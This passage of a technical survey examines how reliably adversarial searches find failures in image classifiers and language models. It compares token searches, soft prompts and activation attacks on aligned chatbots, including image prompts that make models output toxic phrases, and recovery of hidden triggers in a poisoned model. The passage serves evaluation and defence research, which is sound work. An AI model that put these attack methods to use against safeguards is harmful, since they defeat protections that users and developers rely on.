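| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

In total, the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%) undecided. This share should be compared with the share of images it broke, not with the whole test set. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the verifier could have missed solutions for up to 57% of the vulnerable images. For the two networks at 8/255, the limit is about 6%. These limits apply to everything the verifier tried, so a gradient attack alone could have missed more.

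Results from the competition are harder to interpret because its designers select the test cases. For two small vision transformers, for example, they removed every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and every image that a simple bound could prove safe. The remaining images are mostly hard cases, so success rates on them are a poor measure of how often PGD misses adversarial inputs for ordinary images.

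The networks in the competition give a rough idea of what researchers now attempt:

| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

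These are the sizes of the tasks set, and verifiers do not reliably solve all of them. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest lattice network has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but only two inputs, and some VGG16 tasks change a single pixel. Kaulen and colleagues list one verifier from 2025, NNV, that also offers a statistical method for larger networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

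### What carries over to larger models

The networks that verifiers can check are not typical. Training for verifiability leaves fewer units unstable, which makes a network closer to linear within the allowed set. This makes the network easier to verify and probably easier to attack with gradient search too, which may partly explain the stronger attacks' near-perfect record on models G and H. Model H also classifies only 27% of unattacked images correctly, so few people would want to use it.

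Within a single network, the images that a verifier settles may also be easier to attack than the ones it leaves undecided. On models A to F, all the known misses were on images where the attacks had failed and the verifier had not reached a result.

Carlini and colleagues argue that small networks are still useful for testing defences meant for large ones. They expect a defence that fails on a large dataset to fail on a small one too, where a verifier can prove it. Similarly, if an attack misses many solutions in a small network, there is little reason to trust it on a large one, but success on the small network doesn't guarantee success on the large one. None of the three studies measured how the share of misses changes with network size alone, so there is no trend to extend to models with billions of parameters.

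Exact verifiers are much further from handling language models. The competition's benchmark for sentence classification uses a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is 30 numbers derived from the sentence embedding that a separate language model computes, and the proof doesn't cover that language model. The allowed inputs form a box that contains the embeddings of reworded versions of a sentence and every point between them, including points that correspond to no sentence.

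## Is search more reliable in a language model's embedding space than over its tokens?

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle language models, but with short texts, unlike with images, a tester can find rare outputs by trying a great many inputs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this brute-force approach to build test cases with known solutions. The two best text search methods of the time failed on most of them. In the same paper, PGD on images succeeded every time against models that accept both images and text.

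### The brute-force test

Two searches had mostly failed against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output, and this prompted the test. ARCA swaps one token at a time, while GBDA searches over weighted mixtures of tokens. Each search looked for 30 tokens that, placed after a user's question, would make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase. Against GPT-2, a small model without safety training, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases and GBDA in 16%. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in 8% and GBDA in 1%. These results could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were too weak to find inputs that worked against it.

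Carlini and colleagues adapted the planted test for image classifiers to text, using GPT-2:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia as the fixed end of the prompt.
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record what the model outputs next. If there are too many sequences to try them all, try a million random ones.
3. Choose a very rare output as the target. Its frequency was set at one in a million.
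4. Let the attack choose the same number of tokens, and record whether it finds any sequence that produces the target.

For example, the model nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one just before the name. The targets were harmless because the aim was only to see whether a search could find a solution.

The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The table gives the average share of cases solved over eight sets of tests, and the results when the attack could use more tokens than the brute-force solution needed.

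| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the brute-force solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences. At a frequency of one in a million, roughly 2,500 of them would be solutions. Random guessing has a 63% chance of finding a solution within a million tries and a 95% chance within three million. A gradient search that fails in nearly nine cases in ten is therefore doing badly on a problem that random guessing would usually solve given enough tries.

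### Images as a way into the same models

Models that accept images usually convert each image into a series of vectors and feed these to the language model in place of token embeddings. An image is therefore an indirect way to write a soft prompt. Carlini and colleagues started from random images and ran PGD on the pixels for up to 500 steps to make four such models produce toxic phrases. The attack succeeded in every case on all four models and changed the images only slightly, although they had set no tight limit on the changes.

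This 100% is not directly comparable with the 11.1% in the text test, because the models and targets were different and the image test had no planted solution. Mini GPT-4, one of the four, allows a fairer comparison because it passes its images to an unmodified copy of Vicuna, the chatbot on which the text searches had succeeded in at most 8% of cases. PGD easily found embedding inputs that made Vicuna misbehave. It remained unclear whether text could do the same, because an image has many thousands of adjustable numbers and can produce vectors that match no token.

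The paper conjectured that a better text search would also work on aligned chatbots. Zou and colleagues published one the same year, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that GCG used open models to produce texts that also worked on commercial chatbots. The pass rates of 11.1% and 3.1% are therefore out of date as a measure of what attackers can do, but they remain a good example of a failed search that revealed little about the model.

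### Why a gradient is a poor guide to a token swap

The gradient at a token's embedding gives the slope of the loss for small moves away from it. Replacing a token is not a small move. If the old embedding is e and the new one is e′, the gradient predicts that the loss will change by

∇L · (e′ − e)

which is accurate only if the slope stays about the same all the way from e to e′.

Suppose the loss along the straight line from one token to another is 3 − 2t + 5t², where t = 0 is the current token and t = 1 the replacement. The slope at the start is −2.

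| Position on the line | Loss predicted from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.85 |
| t = 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| t = 1 | 1 | 6 |

A search over embeddings would stop near t = 0.2, where the loss is lowest. No token lies there, so a search over tokens must either stay at 3 or jump to 6, and the gradient wrongly indicates that jumping is better. PGD corrects such errors by taking a short step and computing a new gradient, but a token search can't do this because it has no intermediate point to step to.

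Text is also harder to attack than images because it has far fewer places to change. An image attack adds up thousands of tiny changes whose effects the gradient predicts well, and it can succeed even if many of them have the wrong sign. In a text of 20 tokens, a mistake in one token can undo the gains from the others.

GCG deals with the bad predictions by using the gradient only to make a shortlist. It ranks possible replacements at each position, draws a sample from the best-ranked ones, runs the model on each altered text and keeps the one with the lowest real loss. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, shortlists 256 tokens per position and tests 512 swaps per step. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, a text of 20 tokens has about a million possible single swaps, so most never get a test. A text can also be stuck because no single swap helps but some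 pair of swaps would. There are about 480 billion pairs, far too many to try. (Discreteness can also make a search provably hard, which is a separate matter from the weakness of any particular method.)

### Later searches on inputs known to exist

A tester can produce known solutions for any language model by choosing an input, running the model and asking a search to work back from the output. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) did this in *GPT, But Backwards*. They drew 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens for a model with 33 million parameters. Each search saw the model's scores for every possible next token and had to recover the input exactly:

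| Search | How it moves | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | over mixtures of tokens | 79.5% |
| Plain embedding search | over free vectors | 24.6% |
| PIA | over vectors kept close to real tokens, then by swapping tokens | 19.7% |
| PEZ | over free vectors, with gradients computed at the nearest tokens | 14.1% |
| GCG | by swapping tokens | 11.8% |
| ARCA | by swapping tokens | 10.1% |

Worst-case computing time was similar. The two searches that only swap tokens came last, even though the score counted only exact tokens. Skapars and colleagues conclude that gradients taken at continuous inputs are more useful than gradients taken only at real tokens.

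SODA, the paper's own method, gives every position a list of weights, one per token in the vocabulary, and feeds the weighted average of the embeddings to the model. Gradient descent adjusts the weights. At every step, SODA also picks the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether the resulting text already gives the right output. Searching over weights without SODA's other features recovered only 23.4% of inputs, about the same as plain embedding search, so the continuous space alone doesn't explain SODA's lead. The gain came from pulling the weights back towards zero at each step, periodically clearing the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and dropping one of the optimizer's usual corrections. Without the pull towards zero, recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%. A tester who tried only the plain version could easily have attributed its failures to the difficulty of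 the problem.

Recovery also fell sharply with the length of the input:

| Model | 1 token | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 100% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

Model size was a poor predictor of difficulty. The GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters was about as easy as one with 85 million, and easier than a Qwen model with half a billion, whose vocabulary is three times as large. On realistic messages of 15 to 24 tokens, no method recovered any exactly.

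The search here had to recover exactly one particular text among up to 10⁴⁷, whereas an attacker can use any text that works. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often GCG fails when there are many solutions. They are more relevant to hidden triggers, where a model misbehaves only on a specific phrase that someone trained it to respond to. Skapars and colleagues report that SODA found six such triggers in a deliberately poisoned model, each in fewer than 1,000 steps.

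They also propose using the recovery rates to interpret failure. SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so they say that a failed search gives 90% confidence that any input that produces the output has a different length. But the remaining 10% is the probability that SODA misses a four-token input when there is one. The probability that there is one after a failed search also depends on how likely it was beforehand. A tester who was 99% sure of a four-token input before the search should still be 91% sure after it fails, while one who thought it 50% likely should drop to 9%.

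### When the search can see inside

Recovering text is far easier if the search also has access to the model's internal activations at every position, because it can then find the tokens one at a time, in order. For ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that takes at most about 500,000 checks instead of 10⁴⁷.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such search, called PIA above. It finds vectors that reproduce the recorded activations, with a penalty for being far from real tokens, and then compares the nearest tokens at each position with those activations. In this setting, the second stage could recover prompts perfectly. PIA recovered 19.7% when it had only the output scores. It was still looking for the same kind of text, but the scores gave it much less information about which tokens were already right.

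*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also works one position at a time, and moves its vector onto a real token only after the continuous search has finished. It then measures the error of the chosen token separately. This helps distinguish a search that never reaches a good vector from one that reaches a good vector with no suitable token nearby, which a single success rate can't distinguish.

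### The loss and the judge

Most attacks on language models try to make the reply begin with a chosen text. *Claudini* (2026) defines the usual loss for this as

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt with x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where x is the sequence that the attack may choose and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target text. If L is below 0.69, the whole target has a probability of more than one half. Each of its tokens is then the model's top choice, and a model that always outputs its top choice will produce the target.

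*Claudini* ranks token searches by this loss, using equal computing budgets, texts of equal length and targets that the searches' developers had not seen. Like rankings of image attacks, this shows which search reaches the lowest loss, but not how much lower a perfect search would get.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee the unwanted behaviour. Akar demonstrated this on a harmless task, making a model answer English questions in German. He ran the same token search with two losses, using 20 tokens and 250 steps. One was the usual loss, with a German opening sentence as the target. The other measured the distance between the model's internal activations and those produced by adding a fixed vector that pushes the model towards German.

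| Model | Opening sentence as target | Internal activations as target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.3% | 96.7% |

The usual loss failed on most questions for Gemma, even though texts that work exist. Akar also trained one text on 20 questions together and had a larger model rewrite it into readable language halfway through the search. The finished text made Gemma answer in German on 29 of 30 new questions. The failures in the first column are therefore due more to the loss than to Gemma, and a better choice of German sentence might have reduced them.

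The rewriting also raised success on new questions from 73% to 97% while the final loss hardly changed, so two texts with almost the same loss can evidently have very different effects.

The sign of the margin shows whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, but for language models researchers have to choose a criterion for success. When Akar applied his method to refusals in Gemma, its success rate was 91% when measured by a check for typical refusal phrases and 27% when measured by a classifier that judged whether the reply was harmful. A low success rate can therefore result from a strict criterion or from a weak search.

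### How reliable is a search for soft prompts?

Searching for a soft prompt avoids the trouble with token swaps, but it can still fail for the same reasons as PGD on images. Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts of 80 vectors against eight language models, five times each with different random seeds. They describe the results as "curiously sensitive to randomness", so a single unlucky run could make a model look more robust than it is.

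Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, provide a rare comparison of text and embedding attacks on the same models. They steered each model towards a chosen subject and measured how much of the steering survived when an attacker added something to the user's question. They used four attacks:

- A language model wrote suffixes and revised them up to eight times.
- A second language model learned by trial and error to write suffixes of 64 tokens.
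- Gradient descent chose four vectors, each a weighted average of real token embeddings, in 256 steps.
- Gradient descent chose four completely free vectors, in 64 steps.

The last two are soft prompts. The weighted averages include every four-token text, since putting all the weight on one token gives exactly that token's embedding. The table shows how much of the steering remained, averaged over 50 subjects, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

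| Model and steering method | Revised text | Learned text | Averages of tokens | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26% | 22% | 51% | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19% | 29% | 50% | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow such instructions | 85% | 69% | 33% | 33% |
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel for steering | 92% | 96% | 91% | 81% |

Mancelle-3B is Castillo and colleagues' own model. They describe the soft-prompt test as an upper bound for attacks with tokens, but in the first two rows both text attacks did better than either soft prompt. Although soft prompts can represent any text of the same length, the text suffixes were much longer than the soft prompts' four tokens. The text attacks were also optimized on the questions used for scoring, while the soft prompts were tested on new ones.

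The soft-prompt searches were also unfinished. With free vectors, the attack loss was still falling for every model when the search stopped at 64 steps. With averages of tokens, it was still falling for several models after 256 steps. Pintor and colleagues treat a loss that is still improving at the end of an image attack as a warning sign that the attack may be weak, and the same applies here.

Castillo and colleagues checked whether stopping early explained Mancelle-3B's good result by extending the free-vector search to 256 steps. The loss fell slightly further, but 81% of the steering remained, as before, so stopping early does not explain the result. All the runs could still have settled in a poor local minimum. They tuned the step size for each model in a pilot on three subjects, because the typical size of an embedding differed about 3,000-fold between the models.

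### From embeddings to text and back

Every text is also a soft prompt, so ruling out all soft prompts of a given length would rule out all texts of that length. A search can't do this, because the lowest margin it finds may be above the true minimum.

| Result in embedding space | What follows for texts of the same length |
|---|---|
| The search finds a solution | A text solution may or may not exist |
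| The search finds nothing | A text solution may or may not exist |
| A proof shows that there is no solution | No text solution exists |

Akar calls his soft version an upper bound on how well any text could match the target activations. The true optimum over soft prompts is such a bound, but a text could match the activations better than the best soft prompt that a search happens to find.

The case in the first row of the table occurred in the coin-flip experiments of Genewein and colleagues, where there were few enough text prefixes to check every one. Nobody can try every text on a large language model, so after a soft prompt succeeds, it is usually impossible to tell whether any text can do the same.

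The second row leaves more to learn, because a failed search can be strong evidence that no text solution exists, even though it doesn't prove it. Suppose a text has a margin clearly below zero. The margin changes continuously with the embeddings, so vectors close to that text's embeddings are solutions too. An embedding search can therefore succeed by finding any point in that region, and perhaps many other solutions, while a token search has to find the text itself. If an embedding search would find some solution in 95% of the cases where a text solution exists, its failure would lower the probability of a text solution from 50% to 4.8%. A failed token search with ARCA's miss rate of 89% would lower it only to 47%.

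The 95% is an assumption, but a tester could measure it by choosing texts known to trigger a behaviour, running the embedding search and counting how often it finds any solution, whether or not the solution resembles the text. Exact-recovery scores, such as the 24.6% for plain embedding search, are too strict because they also count as failures the cases where the search found good vectors but the nearest tokens were wrong.

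In any case, the conclusion is limited to the input length tested. Even a proof that no four vectors can remove the steering from a model would not show whether a suffix of 64 tokens could.

### Soft prompts on other models

One might also argue that soft prompts tell us little about text because they exploit quirks of a single network that no text could reach. Gupta and colleagues copied soft prompts from the model they had attacked into other models with embeddings of the same length, and the copies almost never worked. Texts found by GCG, however, often work on other models.

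Their mathematical analysis suggests a simpler reason. Two networks can compute the same function while one uses a rotated version of the other's internal coordinates. Changing the input then has the same effect on both, but a change to the first network's internal vectors points in an unrelated direction when applied to the second. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the change typically keeps only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

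But the embeddings of a plain English sentence would probably also fail to transfer to a model with unrelated coordinates. A soft prompt's failure to transfer therefore shows that the two models' coordinates differ, but it doesn't show whether some text could produce the same effect in the model that was attacked.

### Attacks on internal activations

A tester can go further and change the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings at its entrance. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into a first part f and a second part g. The attack looks for a change δ to the activations f(x) that maximizes the loss of

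g( f(x) + δ ), with the length of δ at most ε

using PGD. The network then trains on the changed activations. Their hypothesis is that some failures are hard to trigger from the input but easier to trigger from inside, because a network represents the concepts it uses more compactly there. If a strange phrase and an ordinary one would both set off the same internal process, a search over activations can start that process without finding either phrase.

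The experiments tested adversarial training on activations rather than the search itself. If the attacks on activations found weaknesses that real inputs can also reach, training against them should protect the network from attacks that weren't used in training. On an image classifier, the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks improved by 68% more than with conventional adversarial training. On a text classifier, where conventional training attacked the embeddings, the advantage was only about 1%. In some experiments with a language model that contained hidden triggers, both kinds of training made the model more likely to respond to its triggers. The evidence that activation attacks find the failures that matter is therefore good for images but weak for text.

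Casper and colleagues note that some internal states cannot arise from any real input. The limit ε also excludes some real inputs. Soft prompts without a limit cover every text of the same length, but changes of size at most ε cover only inputs that the network already represents similarly to x. Even a proof that no such change causes a failure would not cover texts whose activations lie further away.

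The result can depend on which vectors the search is allowed to vary. In Mancelle-3B, each token determines one input embedding and 14 further vectors, which the model adds in later layers. In the main free-vector test, Castillo and colleagues varied only the input embedding and calculated the other 14 from it, so that they stayed close to what real tokens produce. When the attack could choose all 15 vectors independently, 28% of the steering remained, compared with 81% in the main test. No text can set the 15 vectors independently, so this drop is weak evidence of what a user could do by typing.

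### Are such relaxed tests worth running?

The case for attacking embeddings or activations rests partly on the weakness of token search. If the only available search over text misses most known solutions, its failure to find an adversarial input is little evidence that none exists, whereas a search in a space where gradients work is at least likely to find something. An attacker who can set embeddings or activations is also stronger than any user, so a model that withstands a thorough attack on them has a margin of safety against texts nobody has thought of.

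However, search in embedding space can find failures that no real input could cause. A single vector in a large model can have thousands of adjustable numbers, and a few such vectors may be enough to produce almost any output. If every model fails, the test can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and training a model to pass it may reduce its performance to prevent failures that could never happen. Testers also can't enter a soft prompt into the deployed system to confirm a failure, as they can with an adversarial image or text.

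The comparison by Castillo and colleagues bears on both arguments. Soft prompts did separate the models rather than defeating them all, since Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its steering while others kept a third to a half. But soft prompts ranked some models differently from the text attacks. Pythia with extra training kept far more of its steering than Qwen under both text attacks, but less than Qwen under both soft prompts. A tester who used only soft prompts would therefore have wrongly expected Qwen to withstand the text attacks better than Pythia, while testing only with text would have missed how easily gradient descent could defeat Pythia.

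## How can repeated failed runs bound the chance of a miss?

Gupta and colleagues found that soft-prompt searches gave different results with different random seeds, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no solution exists. Researchers usually respond by repeating the search from new starting points. If every run fails, the number of failures puts an upper limit on how likely a single run is to find a solution. Estimating the probability that a solution exists requires further assumptions.

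### The restart formula

Suppose a solution exists and a single run finds one with probability p. The run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

This is the probability that all n runs of a search miss. Lagaris and Tsoulos (2007), in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, derive the same formula from basins of attraction. If starting points are uniformly random, p is the share of the allowed set that leads to a solution. When there are several solutions, p is the sum of their basins' shares.

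In the two-valley example, where p is 0.02, a search needs 50 runs on average to find the solution. The probability that 50 runs all miss it is still 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, because some searches take far longer than the average. Bringing the miss probability below 5% takes 149 runs.

| p | Miss after 10 runs | Miss after 100 runs | Miss after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a miss below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
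| 50% | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 0 | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The formula requires independent runs. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (De Amorim, 2026) proves that independent starting points are enough when the search is deterministic, because each result depends only on its own starting point. A tester can easily break this condition by starting each run near the best point of the previous one, which may keep all the runs in the same basin. The textbook chapter *Local Search* (Artint.info) makes the same point about partial restarts, which change only some of the variables. They often work well, but the formula doesn't apply to them.

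The runs can use different attacks, in which case the miss probability is the product of each run's failure probability. Suppose a tester has two attacks, one that succeeds with probability p = 0.02 on each run and one that never works on this model, and doesn't know which is which. If the tester picks one at random and runs it 100 times, the chance of missing the solution is 57%, compared with 36% if the tester runs each attack 50 times.

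With a fixed amount of computing time, the tester also has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. With a budget of 10,000 steps, ten runs of 1,000 steps will all miss the solution 82% of the time if each has a p of 0.02. A hundred runs of 100 steps will all miss it 37% of the time if their p is 0.01, but 90% of the time if it is 0.001. The strategies in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (György and Kocsis, 2014) don't fix the lengths in advance, but keep several runs going and give more steps to the most promising ones. This can save a lot of computation, but a tester can't count the abandoned runs as full failures, because some of them might have reached a solution later.

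### What 299 failures exclude

A tester doesn't know p, but can ask which values of p would make the observed failures unlikely. Let α be the largest probability that the tester would dismiss as bad luck, often 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

For α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the result is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 runs. If p were 1% or more, 299 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so that many failures rule out a p of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level. De Amorim describes a stopping rule by Corominas that uses this calculation to fix the number of runs in advance.

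For n runs, the limit on p at this level is close to 3/n. The 500 restarts by Zhang and colleagues exclude values above about 0.6%, and the 1,000 restarts in SoundnessBench exclude values above 0.3%. Even the 100,000 runs per image by Mądry and colleagues do not exclude values below about 0.003%.

These limits apply to p and don't settle whether a solution exists. If a model has a solution but p is one in a million, all 299 runs still fail 99.97% of the time, so seeing 299 failures barely helps distinguish it from a model with no solution. According to the textbook chapter, restarts will eventually find a solution "given that one exists", provided that a single run sometimes finds one. György and Kocsis's guarantee that uniform random restarts reach the best value of a continuous function likewise holds only as the number of runs goes to infinity.

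The limit also applies only to the attack that produced the failures. If a defence masks its gradients, p may be close to zero for ordinary PGD and close to one for BPDA.

A tester who evaluates many images needs more runs on each one. Suppose 1,000 images all have solutions with a p of exactly 1%. After 299 runs on each, about 50 images will have had no successful run. To keep the chance of even one such image below 5%, the tester needs 983 runs per image.

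### Estimating how many minima remain

Researchers in global optimization were studying a related problem long before research on adversarial inputs began. They start a local search from many random points, a method called multistart, and want to know when they have found all the local minima. To decide, they use where each run ended as well as the number of failures.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, treat each run as a draw from a bag of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a local minimum, and its share of the balls is the size of that minimum's basin. Neither the number of colours nor their shares are known. Before the first draw, every number of minima counts as equally likely, and so does every way of dividing the allowed set among their basins. If n runs have found w different minima, the expected total number is then

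w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

For example, suppose eight runs end at three minima, one five times, another twice and the third once. The estimated total is 3 × 7/3 = 7, so four minima are probably still missing. The formula uses only n and w, so a split of three, three and two would give the same result.

The simplest rule is to stop when the estimate rounds to w. The estimated number of missing minima is w(w + 1)/(n − w − 2), and it falls to one half when

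n = 2w(w + 1) + w + 2

| Minima found | Runs needed before stopping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 46 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 6 | 92 |
| 100 | 20,302 |

The required number of runs grows with the square of the number of minima found. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (Doicu, Zhao and Doicu, 2020) gives this as a reason such rules are inefficient for functions with many minima.

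The rule can also stop a search too early. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (Toyoura and Kanayama, 2020) examines the rule on a standard two-variable test function with six minima, whose basins each fill between 2.2% and 35.2% of the search region. Once a search has found all six, the rule requires 92 runs in total, but in a third of trials the search would stop before finding all six.

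The table suggests why. A search that has found only five minima stops after 67 runs, and 67 runs have about a 23% chance of missing a basin of 2.2%. Rounding also makes the stopping rule lenient. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's separate formula for the probability that no minimum is missing gives only 63% for six minima after 92 runs. Reaching 95% would take about 820 runs.

Lagaris and Tsoulos compared the Bayesian rule with others on 21 test functions. On 17 of them, it found every minimum in an average search. On three functions with three or four variables, it found an average of 13 out of 30 minima, 61 out of 100 and 12 out of 100. One of their own rules found 29, 97 and 95, but used 70 to 1,100 times as many function evaluations. On a function with 527 minima, the Bayesian rule found them all but would need about 557,000 runs before stopping. It therefore runs for too long when there are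 many minima that are easy to find, and stops too soon when most minima have small basins.

A tester looking for adversarial inputs should worry most about small basins. In the two-valley example, the first seven runs all end in the wide valley 87% of the time, and the rule then stops without finding the solution. This happens largely because of the assumption about basin sizes, which makes a split of 98% and 2% no more likely than one of 60% and 40%.

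Boender and Rinnooy Kan don't claim any rule can guarantee success. They also propose rules that weigh the effort of another run against the harm of stopping too soon, so users have to state how much each matters to them. On one test function with ten minima, only the most cautious of their four rules kept the search going long enough to find the last one, and that search ran about twice as long as necessary.

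Some problems offer a way to check the list of solutions that doesn't depend on the search. Doicu and colleagues searched for arrangements of equal masses that keep their shape as they collapse under gravity. A theorem from topology gives an equation that the full list of arrangements must satisfy, provided none is degenerate. If the equation fails, the list is incomplete or contains a mistake, though an incomplete list could still satisfy it by chance. Nobody has a comparable equation for the adversarial inputs of an ordinary image classifier.

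### Good–Turing estimation

The Good–Turing estimate is simpler and needs no assumption about basin sizes. According to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, it goes back to the cryptographic work of Good and Turing in the Second World War. It estimates the probability that the next draw will be something not seen before:

(number of outcomes seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

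This works because each run can be treated as a new run added to the others. Its end point is new when no other run ended there, so the estimate is the share of runs with a unique end point. For the eight runs that ended at three minima five times, twice and once, that share is 1/8, or 12.5%. The Bayesian formula for the same quantity, w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)), gives 21%.

The estimate can be far off with few runs. If the first seven runs in the two-valley example all end in the wide valley, no end point has been reached exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true probability of reaching the other valley is 2%.

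On image classifiers, the opposite problem is more likely. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, different runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. If 1,000 runs all end at different points with a positive margin, the Good–Turing estimate is 1,000/1,000, or 100%, whether or not the model has a solution. The estimate correctly predicts that the next run will end somewhere new, but it doesn't show whether that run will find a solution.

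The other rules that count repeated end points also fail here. In the Bayesian formula, w equals n, so the denominator is −2 and the estimate is meaningless. De Amorim tested a rule by Ohsaki and Yamakawa, which compares the hypothesis that all minima have been found with the hypothesis that one is missing. An end point that appears only once adds about 0.37 to the rule's score however long the search lasts, so the score may never fall below the stopping threshold. On 19 of 34 datasets, the rule failed to stop within 1,000 runs in every one of 200 repetitions.

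Grouping the end points, for example by recording only whether each run succeeded, doesn't solve the problem. After 1,000 failures, no outcome has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is also wrong if a solution with a small basin exists. The limit of about 3/n on p is more informative than either result.

Good–Turing works better if the tester counts broken images instead of end points. Suppose a tester runs an attack 100 times on each of 1,000 images, without stopping at the first success. The attack breaks 450 images, ten of them in only one run each. By the same argument of setting runs aside, one more run on every image would break about 10/100 = 0.1 new images. If 200 images had been broken in only one run each, the prediction would be two new images, and the search would clearly be unfinished. The estimate covers only the next few runs, so it can't be used to rule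 out a group of images that each run has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking.

### The chance that another run improves the result

De Amorim studied restarts of k-means++, a method that divides data into clusters. It begins with randomly chosen cluster centres and improves them until they stop changing, so a poor start can produce a poor clustering. Researchers commonly run it 10, 20, 50 or 100 times and keep the best clustering, usually without justifying the number.

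The proposed criterion includes a bound that holds even if every run ends at a different point. Suppose a tester plans r independent runs and will record the lowest margin that each one reaches. At most one run can be strictly better than all the others. Since the runs are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be that one, so the probability that the last run beats all earlier ones is at most

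1/r

The 100th run therefore has at most a 1% chance of setting a new record. Adding up the chances for each run gives an average of at most about five records in 100 runs, including the first run, and at most about 12 in 100,000 runs.

The full criterion also uses the Good–Turing estimate and a third bound, based on how often the best result has recurred. After at least six runs, it stops as soon as the smallest of the three falls to half the tolerance that the user has chosen. With a tolerance of 5%, the 1/r bound alone ends the search after 40 runs. The table compares the criterion with three older rules at this tolerance on 34 datasets:

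| Rule | Median number of runs | Median gap to the best known result |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | 7 | 0.061% |
| De Amorim | 32 | 0.002% |
| Corominas | 299 | about 0 |
| Ohsaki and Yamakawa | 1,000 (the cap) | about 0 |

For clustering, 32 runs look like a sensible compromise, because a result 0.002% worse than the best is nearly as useful. A near miss doesn't count in an attack, because an input with a margin even slightly above zero isn't adversarial.

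The 1/r bound is also easy to misread because it concerns a single run. In the two-valley example, a search of 40 runs has a 45% chance of missing the solution. The next run has only a 2% chance of finding it, so stopping satisfies the criterion, even though a few hundred more runs would almost certainly find it. The full criterion would usually stop after six runs here, when the miss probability is still 89%, because all six end at the same value and the Good–Turing estimate is zero.

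Even after 100,000 runs, a tester should expect an even chance that another 100,000 will find a better result. This follows from the same argument as the bound, because if ties are impossible, the best of the 200,000 runs is equally likely to be in either half. The bound limits how often improvements occur, but not how large they are. For the images that Mądry and colleagues tested, the improvement would probably be tiny, since the final losses fell in a narrow range.

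### From failures to the probability of a solution

The miss probability M also determines how likely a solution still is after a failed search. If b is the probability of a solution before the search, the formula is again

b·M / (b·M + 1 − b)

If p were the same for every solution, M would be (1 − p)ⁿ. In practice, some solutions are easy to find and others are hard, so M is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all the cases in which a solution exists. Using the average p instead can make M look far too small. Suppose half the solutions have a p of 4% and the other half have a p of zero. The average p is 2%, which would give a miss probability of 4.8% after 150 runs. The true value is just over 50%, because the search never finds the second half.

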